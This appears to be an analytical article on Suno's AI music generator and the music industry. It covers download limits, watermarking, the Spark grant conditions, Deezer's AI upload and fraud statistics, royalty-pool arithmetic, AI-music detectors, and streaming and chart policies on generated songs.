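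Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former Warner executive, calls the company's approach "open studios, not walled gardens". He argues that if the industry had insisted on closed systems over the past 25 years, there would be no streaming as people know it, no legal user-generated content on such a scale, and no producers making hits in their bedrooms. Streaming is an odd example, because Spotify's subscribers can't take its songs elsewhere as ordinary files. Bedroom producers are a better example, because they had to export their songs to release them.

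Warner's reasons for allowing downloads are unclear. In Music Business Worldwide's *On… Suno, Songkick, and a Reddit Revolt*, the site's founder, Tim Ingham, suggested that Kyncl feared driving users to less restrained foreign competitors. That is plausible, and some Reddit users predicted that a Chinese model would fill any gap. But Warner also had a more immediate reason not to drive away Suno's customers, since they were paying for downloads and Warner was about to share Suno's revenue.

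Suno's resistance to a walled garden is also hard to reconcile with Shulman's argument that people mostly don't want to take their songs elsewhere. If that were true of paying customers, losing downloads would do Suno very little harm, yet the company promised users in November 2025 that downloads weren't going away.

### What users lose when downloads end

Without downloads, a subscriber can't put a song on Spotify, use it in a video, edit it in other software or keep their own copy. A song made for a wedding, for example, is available only while the company keeps the service running and the song online. Udio gave its users two days to download the songs they wanted to keep.

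Suno's limits, which took effect on 3 September, are milder. Pro subscribers get 20 downloads a month and Premier subscribers get 60, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). One download covers a song in every format, along with its separate instrument and vocal tracks, and repeat downloads don't count towards the limit. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month. People who cancel can still play and share their songs.

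The limits also apply to songs made before September, while subscribers still had unlimited downloads. A Pro subscriber with 500 old songs would need 25 months to download them all without paying extra. In its FAQ, Suno addresses customers who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads, but the only option it gives them is to cancel. Mubert (2026), which sells a rival music generator, reported in mid-October that the limits were unchanged and that Suno still hadn't published a price for extra downloads.

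Since September, subscribers can't release, sell or license a song until they have used a download on it, and free downloads never carry commercial rights. Under Suno's terms, rights holders may also be entitled to collect revenue when users distribute songs on other platforms. Brody's statement that generated songs are original creations suggests that this won't apply to ordinary ones, but the wording of the terms doesn't rule it out.

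### What the safeguards can prevent

Suno says that download limits make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. The limits do raise the cost, to 40 to 50 cents a song for a subscriber who uses either plan's full allowance. Someone who wants to release 400 songs a month now needs 20 Pro accounts, which cost $160 to $200 a month in total. Previously, a single account had no download limit.

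But the limits restrict individual subscribers far more than they restrict total exports. If all 2 million subscribers had only the Pro allowance and used it fully, they could still export 40 million songs a month, or about 1.3 million a day. Premier subscribers can also export without limit from Studio, Suno's editing software. Suno made that exception for professionals, and working through Studio takes more effort, but a determined spammer could buy a Premier account. People can also record a song as it plays, though they wouldn't get commercial rights that way.

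A watermark is a hidden signal in the audio that software can detect but listeners shouldn't notice. A distributor that checks for it can identify a Suno song before sending it to streaming services, even if the uploader claims to have recorded it. Distributors have a reason to check, because Spotify charges them for tracks with blatantly faked plays. Shulman promised in August that Suno's tools would be durable and hard to tamper with, but Suno's announcements include no test results to support this.

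Fingerprinting, which the labels used to search Suno's training data, can recognise a known song without a hidden signal. It can help distributors match uploads to songs Suno has generated, and it can stop users from uploading commercial recordings for Suno to rework. Suno named Audible Magic as one of the companies that screen uploads. Musixmatch, a lyrics company, checks prompts and generated songs against existing lyrics and compositions. If these checks work well, they should catch requests like those GEMA used in its tests, which included the original lyrics.

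These tools depend on other companies using them, and they can't help with songs from generators that don't add a watermark. A watermark also can't show how much of a song is human work. It disappears if Gatie has a band re-record a Suno demo from scratch, even though the melody may be Suno's, and it may remain when a songwriter sings their own words over a generated backing track.

None of these safeguards stops people from releasing generic songs labelled as AI-generated, or makes up for training on music without permission. They are most useful against fraud and close copying, the problems that Suno and its partners have the strongest shared interest in solving.

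### Grants with conditions

Suno also pays some musicians directly through Spark, a programme for unsigned artists that it launched in June 2026. *Introducing Spark* (Sinclair and Nguyen, 2026) presented it as help for musicians who lack money and connections. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is paying grants to independent artists* reports that the grants range from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. In return, artists must promote their songs on several social media platforms and say that they made the songs with Suno.

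In the fine print, under the heading "Good Vibes Only", participants agreed never to portray Suno, its staff or its products "in a negative light", during the programme or afterwards. Suno could remove anyone who did. The clause drew immediate criticism, including in Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026).

Suno then seems to have softened it. Mxdwn, a music news site, later quoted a version that forbids participants only to "disparage Spark or its participants" and lets them speak honestly about their experience. Suno doesn't appear to have announced or explained the change. Unlike the original, the newer wording would let an artist criticise Suno's training data or song generator.

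Other conditions drew criticism. RouteNote, a music distributor, cites reports that Spark artists must grant Suno a broad licence that includes derivative works and let other users remix their songs, and that they may have to avoid rival AI companies for a time after leaving. Suno can keep using their names and likenesses in its marketing after the programme ends.

When he announced the Believe deal, Shulman cited Spark as an example of Suno's support for independent artists. A $10,000 grant would be a large sum for most of them, and probably more than many will ever receive from the training licences. But Suno is paying the Spark artists to make and promote music with its product, not for the use of recordings they had already made. Their praise is weak evidence of what musicians think of Suno, especially if they joined under the original clause.

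## What generated songs do to streaming services and royalties

Musicians who have nothing to do with Suno could lose money because of it, since most streaming services pay everyone from a shared pool. Any royalties that go to generated songs leave less for other musicians, and the size of the loss depends on how often people play those songs. The best data comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run AI-detection software on new tracks since January 2025. Deezer sells that software, so it benefits when the industry worries about AI music, though several of its figures are reassuring.

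### Many uploads, few plays

Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reports that AI songs made up more than half of uploads for all of June, but Deezer's phrase "on peak days" suggests the monthly average may have been lower.

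The table adds earlier figures from StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* and Music Business Worldwide's database entry *Deezer*. The last column is an estimate based on the other two.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | About 90,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
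| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Roughly 90,000 |

AI uploads grew ninefold in 17 months, while the number of other tracks hardly changed, so there is no sign yet that musicians are releasing less. These estimates are rough because Deezer rounds its percentages and its software misses some AI tracks.

Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and had detected more than 42 million in total by the end of August 2026. The difference is over 28 million in eight months, or nearly 118,000 a day, well above any daily figure Deezer has published. Deezer may also have scanned older tracks, which would help explain the gap.

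Listening figures are far smaller. Fully AI-generated tracks get between 1% and 3% of plays on Deezer, and in 2025 the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent, meaning they came from bots. If 85% is typical, real people playing AI tracks account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on Deezer.

Each track counts as one upload, even if nobody plays it. Plays are spread very unevenly, and an unknown act's first song competes with every hit of the past 60 years. The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* reports that when Spotify stopped paying for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams, musicians and their unions argued that 86% of the tracks on the service would fall below that line. People presumably made most of those tracks.

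Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Its July announcement, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), gives this as the reason for their low share of plays. So the 1–3% figure can't show how many people would play generated songs on a service that recommended them.

Deezer checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists of 57% of them (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). A small share of AI tracks could produce this result. If each person had 500 songs and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, one AI track in every 600 songs would be enough. The finding shows that generated songs reach ordinary listeners, but gives little indication of how often those listeners play them.

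Billboard put Suno's output at 7 million songs a day, so even if Suno had made all 90,000 of the AI tracks Deezer receives daily, they would be about 1.3% of its output. This is better evidence than any Shulman has offered for his claim that people mostly don't take their songs elsewhere.

No other large service seems to publish AI's share of its plays. Spotify's best-known figure is the 75 million "spammy tracks" it has removed, but that includes duplicates, artificially short tracks and other spam, so it isn't a count of AI songs. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) and other outlets reported the figure as news in October 2026, but Spotify had already announced over 75 million removals in autumn 2025, covering the previous 12 months. Spotify had either removed about the same number again or repeated the old figure.

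### How the royalty pool works

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services use what the trade calls a pro rata model, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. The service puts part of its income into a pool and divides it by share of plays:

payment for a track = pool × (plays of that track / all plays)

Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 1 billion plays, all of human-made songs. Each play earns a tenth of a cent, and an artist with 1 million plays gets $1,000. (The service pays the label or distributor, which passes on the artist's share, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

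If listeners switch 1% of their plays, or 10 million, to AI tracks, human musicians collectively lose $10,000. If every musician loses the same share of plays, the artist has 990,000 plays and gets $990.

The result is much the same if people play the AI tracks in addition to their usual music. The artist still has 1 million plays, but the same $1 million is now divided among 1.01 billion plays, so the artist's payment falls to $990.10. Undetected bots have the same effect because their fake plays also add to the total.

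If the service detects the fake plays and excludes them from the calculation, most of the loss disappears. Removing 85% of the 10 million additional plays leaves 1.5 million, and the artist gets $998.50.

New subscribers change the result by enlarging the pool. Suppose people who sign up for the generated songs add $20,000, and play those songs 10 million times and human-made songs 10 million times. The pool and the number of plays both grow by 2%, so a play still earns a tenth of a cent. The artist still gets $1,000, and human musicians as a group gain $10,000.

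| What happens | Pool | Plays that count | AI tracks receive | Human musicians receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | $1,000,000 | 1,000 million | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| AI tracks replace 1% of plays | $1,000,000 | 1,000 million | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| AI plays are additional, or fake and undetected | $1,000,000 | 1,010 million | $9,901 | $990,099 |
| 85% of the additional plays are fake and removed | $1,000,000 | 1,001.5 million | $1,498 | $998,502 |
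| New subscribers enlarge the pool | $1,020,000 | 1,020 million | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |

Human musicians as a group avoid losing royalties only if generated songs add at least as much money to the royalty pool as they take from it. No service appears to have published evidence that people subscribe to hear generated songs, and Deezer is betting that some subscribers would pay to avoid them.

The formula gives a small loss when applied to Deezer's own figures. If AI tracks get 3% of plays and Deezer removes 85% of those plays as fake, the remaining plays take a little under 0.5% of the royalty pool. If Deezer didn't remove the fake plays, AI tracks would take 3%.

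An average can hide a large loss for a few musicians, though. Generated music can probably replace the anonymous piano in a sleep playlist more easily than it can replace a favourite singer. If all of the $10,000 in the example came from musicians who had been earning $50,000 between them from such playlists, they would lose a fifth of that income while everyone else lost nothing.

Spotify pays no royalties on tracks below its 1,000-stream minimum, which limits the damage somewhat. If the 10 million AI plays were spread over 20,000 tracks with 500 plays each, none of those tracks would earn anything. But the rule also denies royalties to human beginners whose tracks fall below the minimum.

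### Forecasts of lost income

CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned the most widely quoted forecast from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. Deezer, which took part in the study, summarises it as finding that nearly 25% of creators' revenue is at risk by 2028, which could amount to as much as €4 billion. That implies total revenue of about €16 billion.

The study, published in December 2024, projected that by 2028 generated music would account for about 20% of streaming services' revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for films, adverts and videos. It assumed that governments would not change the rules. An earlier study for the German and French collecting societies had reached a similar figure, 27% by 2028. Collecting societies want laws that make AI companies pay, so they had a reason to publish alarming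 numbers. Revenue described as "at risk" will also not necessarily be lost.

Nearly two years later, the streaming part of the forecast looks much too high. If genuine plays of AI tracks are at most about 0.45% of Deezer's total, their share would have to grow more than fortyfold to reach the forecast 20%. Deezer lowers that figure by excluding AI tracks from its recommendations, but Universal, which earns money from every large service, has told investors that it sees no material dilution.

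The part of the forecast about music libraries could still turn out to be right. Deezer's statistics don't include a background track that a café owner or video editor generates instead of licensing one, and the composer who would have got the job may never hear about it. Shulman's refusal to supply AI video makers doesn't prevent this, because Suno's subscribers can use their own songs in videos. This is the most worrying part of the forecast and the hardest to check, because public data on this kind of work is scarce.

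### Whether listeners can tell, and whether they care

The polling company Ipsos ran the largest listening test for Deezer in November 2025. It played two AI songs and one human-made song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and Deezer reports that 97% could not tell the difference. Deezer didn't say in its announcement which generator made the AI songs.

The 3% pass rate is strangely low. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, people tossing a coin for each one would pass 12.5% of the time. A simple explanation is that people tend to assume a person made the song. Someone who called 80% of songs human without listening to them would pass about 3% of the time. So the test shows that the AI songs didn't arouse much suspicion, but it doesn't show that nobody could hear a difference. It also used only three songs, and others might have given a different result.

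*Echoes of Humanity*, a 2025 paper, describes a more careful test using songs that people had made with Suno. Listeners heard a generated song and a human-made one and had to pick out the generated one. They did so more reliably when the two songs were similar, and many said they had listened for oddities in the voice or the sound. This would make sense if the differences are real but small, because they would be harder to notice between songs that differ in many other ways, such as a country song and a techno track. The generated songs came from models older than v6, so the results may already be out of date.

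Experiments on whether people like a song less when they believe it is AI-generated have had mixed results. Shank and colleagues tested this in *AI Composer Bias* (2023), before Suno was available. People liked classical excerpts less when they thought an AI had composed them, but being told that an AI had composed electronic music made no difference. The researchers suspected that electronic music already sounds like something a machine might make. If they were right, an AI label would hurt a generated folk ballad more than a generated dance track.

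Most people say they want to know whether a song is AI-generated, even if they can't hear the difference. Ipsos surveyed another 9,000 people for Deezer in 2026, including 6,672 who use streaming services.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI music should carry a label, including AI-assisted tracks | 80% |
| Fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods | 69% |
| Fully AI-generated tracks should stay out of the main charts | 60% |
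| It is acceptable for a favourite artist to produce, mix or master with AI | 45% |
| I would like to filter out fully AI-generated music (streaming users) | 41% |
| I would listen to it at least once, out of curiosity (streaming users) | 61% |

Opinion varies by country. In Brazil, 61% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% overall. In the United States, the share who thought so fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%.

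It is easy to tell a pollster that you want AI-generated music labelled. About twice as many people want labels as want to avoid the music altogether, which suggests that many would read the label and keep listening. Deezer is about to introduce a switch that removes fully AI-generated tracks from search results, and the proportion of subscribers who use it should be better evidence of their preferences than survey answers.

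Deezer also contrasts its playlist data with the 74% of streaming users who think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says that listeners' impressions of their own playlists differ a good deal from the reality. He is probably right, but the two figures describe different people, and Deezer didn't ask the new subscribers what they thought their playlists contained.

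### How detectors work, and whom they get wrong

Deezer's software looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that a generator leaves in the audio. To turn compressed codes back into sound, a generator's decoder has to produce many audio samples from each code, which can leave faint, regular patterns across the frequencies. Recordings of real instruments rarely contain these patterns. They differ between generators, so the software can also identify which one made a track.

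Deezer says the software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. If it checked 90,000 tracks of each kind a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks daily and wrongly flag up to 9 human-made ones, with the wrongly flagged tracks adding up to as many as 3,300 a year. Billboard uses the software to identify AI songs in its charts, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of it.

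Both error rates could be worse on difficult material. Deezer gives them alongside data from June 2026, three months before v6 came out. It says it can add almost any generator once it has examples to learn from, and that it is getting better at recognising unfamiliar ones, but a new model may still be harder to catch for a while. Deezer's own researchers have warned in published work that a detector with an excellent test score can fail on generators it wasn't trained on, and on audio altered by, for example, shifting the pitch or saving it in another format, either of which a spammer can do in seconds.

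Songs made only partly with AI are even harder to detect. Lanternier told Reuters that Deezer's new filter won't cover AI-assisted tracks for this reason, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). Re-recording a generated demo also completely removes the traces that detectors look for, along with any watermark. Yet 80% of people in Deezer's survey want labels on AI-assisted music too, which no detector can reliably provide. Spotify relies on musicians to disclose such uses, and admits that a song without a disclosure may still involve AI.

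If Deezer made the opposite mistake and flagged a musician's own album, it would label the album as AI-generated and stop recommending it. Deezer labels whole albums, which it says reduces errors, but any error then affects every song on the album. Since July it has also been deleting AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months. A beginner whose song is wrongly flagged could lose recommendations and then listeners, and Deezer could eventually delete the song. Deezer's announcement of the policy doesn't mention an appeal.

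Deezer's software may also wrongly flag some kinds of human-made music more often than others. Many musicians use AI software to separate a recording into its parts or to clean up a vocal. This software passes the sound through a neural network, which could leave its own traces. An independent test should check whether Deezer's software confuses these traces with those of a music generator.

Spotify is more cautious, saying in a statement quoted by Stereogum that AI detection "has limitations, and it will only get harder as generative AI evolves". It therefore combines several outside detectors with upload patterns, listeners' behaviour and other signals. This should reduce false accusations, but it also means that a generated song that is uploaded and played like a normal release will probably go undetected.

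### What services and charts do with AI songs

The services disagree about whether AI music is a problem in itself or only when someone uses it to deceive. The table is based on their announcements and on Houghton's (2026) comparison in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*.

| Service | How it identifies AI songs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Its own detector | Labels them, doesn't recommend them, deletes those involved in fraud or unplayed for six months |
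| Spotify | Disclosure, reviews of artist profiles and a mix of other signals | Pays normal royalties, but doesn't recommend spam or, by default, artists who aren't real people |
| Tidal | Detection software | Pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks |
| Apple Music and Amazon Music | Information from distributors | Require tags and proof of consent for training data |
| Bandcamp | Reports from users and its own judgement | Bans music made wholly or largely by AI |

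YouTube Music has also introduced AI labels, as McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, notes.

Bandcamp has the strictest rule, a ban on generated music, which suits customers who buy directly from musicians. But its enforcement is among the weakest, because the company reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone. This gives musicians with an unusually polished sound some reason to be nervous.

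Spotify's rule concerns the artist's identity rather than the music. Since September it has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent someone who doesn't exist. Artists can appeal against the badge. It is a response to cases like the Velvet Sundown. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they’re AI generated* (2026) describes this as a fake band whose creators distributed AI-generated photos of its imaginary members.

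The rule can produce odd results. A poet who writes her own lyrics but performs as an invented persona, as with Xania Monet, could get the badge, and Spotify could stop recommending her songs. Someone who uploads a hundred Suno songs made from one-line prompts under their own name and photograph would not get the badge, though Spotify's spam filter might stop them. But it is easier for Spotify to check whether a person exists than to decide how much of a song they made.

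The charts have moved towards excluding fully generated songs. On 29 July 2026 the three major labels, Believe, BMG and others proposed rules that would keep out works that are "purely synthetic or generated by unauthorized AI models", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. Under the proposal, AI-assisted tracks could chart only if they used legitimate tools and were labelled, according to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026). Interspace Music's *IFPI Sets Global AI Chart Rules* reports that IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, announced a similar global framework on 30 July.

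Australia adopted the principles quickly, and may have been the first to do so. ARIA (2026), the trade body that runs the country's charts, has barred wholly AI-generated tracks since the chart dated 31 August. According to McGuirk's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026), the change followed the success of an Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. To qualify, a recording must be "substantially human made". An AI lead vocal disqualifies a song, but AI backing vocals don't necessarily, as RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* explains.

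The condition about authorised models could cause trouble for Suno. Warner, BMG and Believe have licensed its latest model, v6, while Universal and Sony are suing over it. All five backed the proposal, so they agree that charts should accept only legitimate tools, but they evidently disagree on whether v6 is one. They might therefore disagree on whether a singer who records her own lead vocal over a v6 backing track qualifies.

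### Shulman's answer to "slop"

Shulman says that people throw the word "slop" around without meaning anything by it. He told Sequoia Capital that some use it for streaming fraud, but that "the fraud part is bad" and the use of AI to make the music is "an implementation detail". He made his laptop comparison in the same answer, saying that people had feared a flood then too.

Deezer's figures support him on one point: removing every generated song would leave most of the fraud on the service in place. Fraud accounted for 8% of plays in 2025. Even if AI tracks had 3% of plays and 85% of those were fake, they would account for about 2.6 percentage points of that 8%. At least two-thirds of the fake plays therefore went to tracks Deezer hadn't identified as AI.

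A play of an AI track was up to ten times as likely to be fake as the average play. This is because fraudsters need many songs, which someone had to make or steal before AI. A million fake plays of one song by an unknown artist look suspicious, while 100 plays each of 10,000 songs attract little attention.

In 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with using bots to collect more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he could generate about 661,000 plays a day and spread them over a catalogue that grew to hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Prosecutors quoted an email in which he said he needed a huge number of songs quickly to get round the services' fraud checks. The scheme began years before Suno existed, but Suno lets anyone with a subscription generate the songs such a scheme needs. The download limits it introduced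 in September are a partial admission of that.

The law firm Venable (2026) says the central risk is how abundance changes incentives, not abundance itself. Shulman treats the fraud and the AI as separate matters. They are morally separate, since a parent who makes a song for a five-year-old has nothing to do with Smith's bots, but they are economically connected because the low cost of generating songs makes both the parent's song and Smith's fraud possible.

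The laptop comparison fits honest users better. It implies that most of the new music will go unheard and a few new acts will find an audience, which is roughly what has happened. Xania Monet's songs had more than 17 million streams by September 2025 and had earned an estimated €42,800 in under two months, according to Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music*. Deezer researcher Manuel Moussallam wondered whether AI songs might be a new niche genre or appeal especially to young people, but in August 2025 he told NPR that much of the music was essentially spam, as Michigan Public (2025) reports.

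The comparison between Suno and laptop production is weaker on quantity. A teenager with a laptop still needed hours to finish a beat, so the supply of music grew roughly with the number of people making it. One Suno user can generate hundreds of songs in a weekend. By one streaming service's count, most plays of generated songs also came from bots, which wasn't the case for music made on laptops.

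Deezer could help show how much of this involves Suno, because its software can identify which generator made a track. But the company doesn't appear to have published a breakdown by generator or the fraud rate for each. Hypebot reports that Universal and Sony have sued DistroKid, which delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services, to try to reveal how much Suno music it handles. Until someone releases those numbers, nobody outside the companies can say whether Suno's paying customers are mostly hobbyists who upload the occasional song or include a small group responsible for much of the generated uploads.
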